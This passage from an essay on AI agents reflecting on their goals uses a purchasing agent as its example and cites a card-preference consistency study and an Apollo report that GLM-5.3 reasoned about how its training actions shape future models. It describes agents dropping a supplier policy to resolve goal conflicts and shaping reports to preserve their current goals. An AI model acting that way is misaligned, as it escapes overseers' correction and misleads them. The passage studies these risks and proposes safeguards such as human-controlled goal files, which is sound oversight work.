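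They expect more capable agents to examine their goals more often. An agent doing a long task needs to abandon plans that aren't working, so it has to ask whether it would now choose differently if it started again from an earlier decision. The purchasing agent, for example, might drop a supplier or a whole restocking plan. If it asked the same question about its highest-level goals, as a scheduled goal review is meant to make it do, it might abandon those too.

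To test how models respond to inconsistent preferences, Lucassen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to choose between pairs of cards in the game *Dominion*. Sometimes the choices formed a cycle, in which a model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone could exploit such preferences by charging the model a little for each swap until it was back to the card it started with. The researchers then asked the model whether it would change its preferences to remove the cycle. GPT-4 always chose to do so, under all six wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept the cycle.

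This is weak evidence about important goals. Both models are old, the preferences were about cards, and removing a contradiction may just be good reasoning. But the purchasing agent's goals can also conflict, since the cheapest order is often not the one that best fits the policy on certified suppliers. An agent that tried to make its goals consistent could do so by dropping the policy.

Reflection could instead make a goal harder to change. Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026) that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions in training would affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Similarly, an agent whose monthly report leads to new instructions might write the report in a way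 that preserves its current goals.

Neither study involved a scheduled review, so we don't know how often either problem would occur in one. The company can reduce the risk of both by keeping the approved goals in a file that the agent can't edit and having a person decide on any change. The agent can still point out conflicts between its goals and describe how it has been resolving them. The reviewer should also compare the agent's conduct with the approved goals, because an agent could reinterpret a goal without changing its wording.
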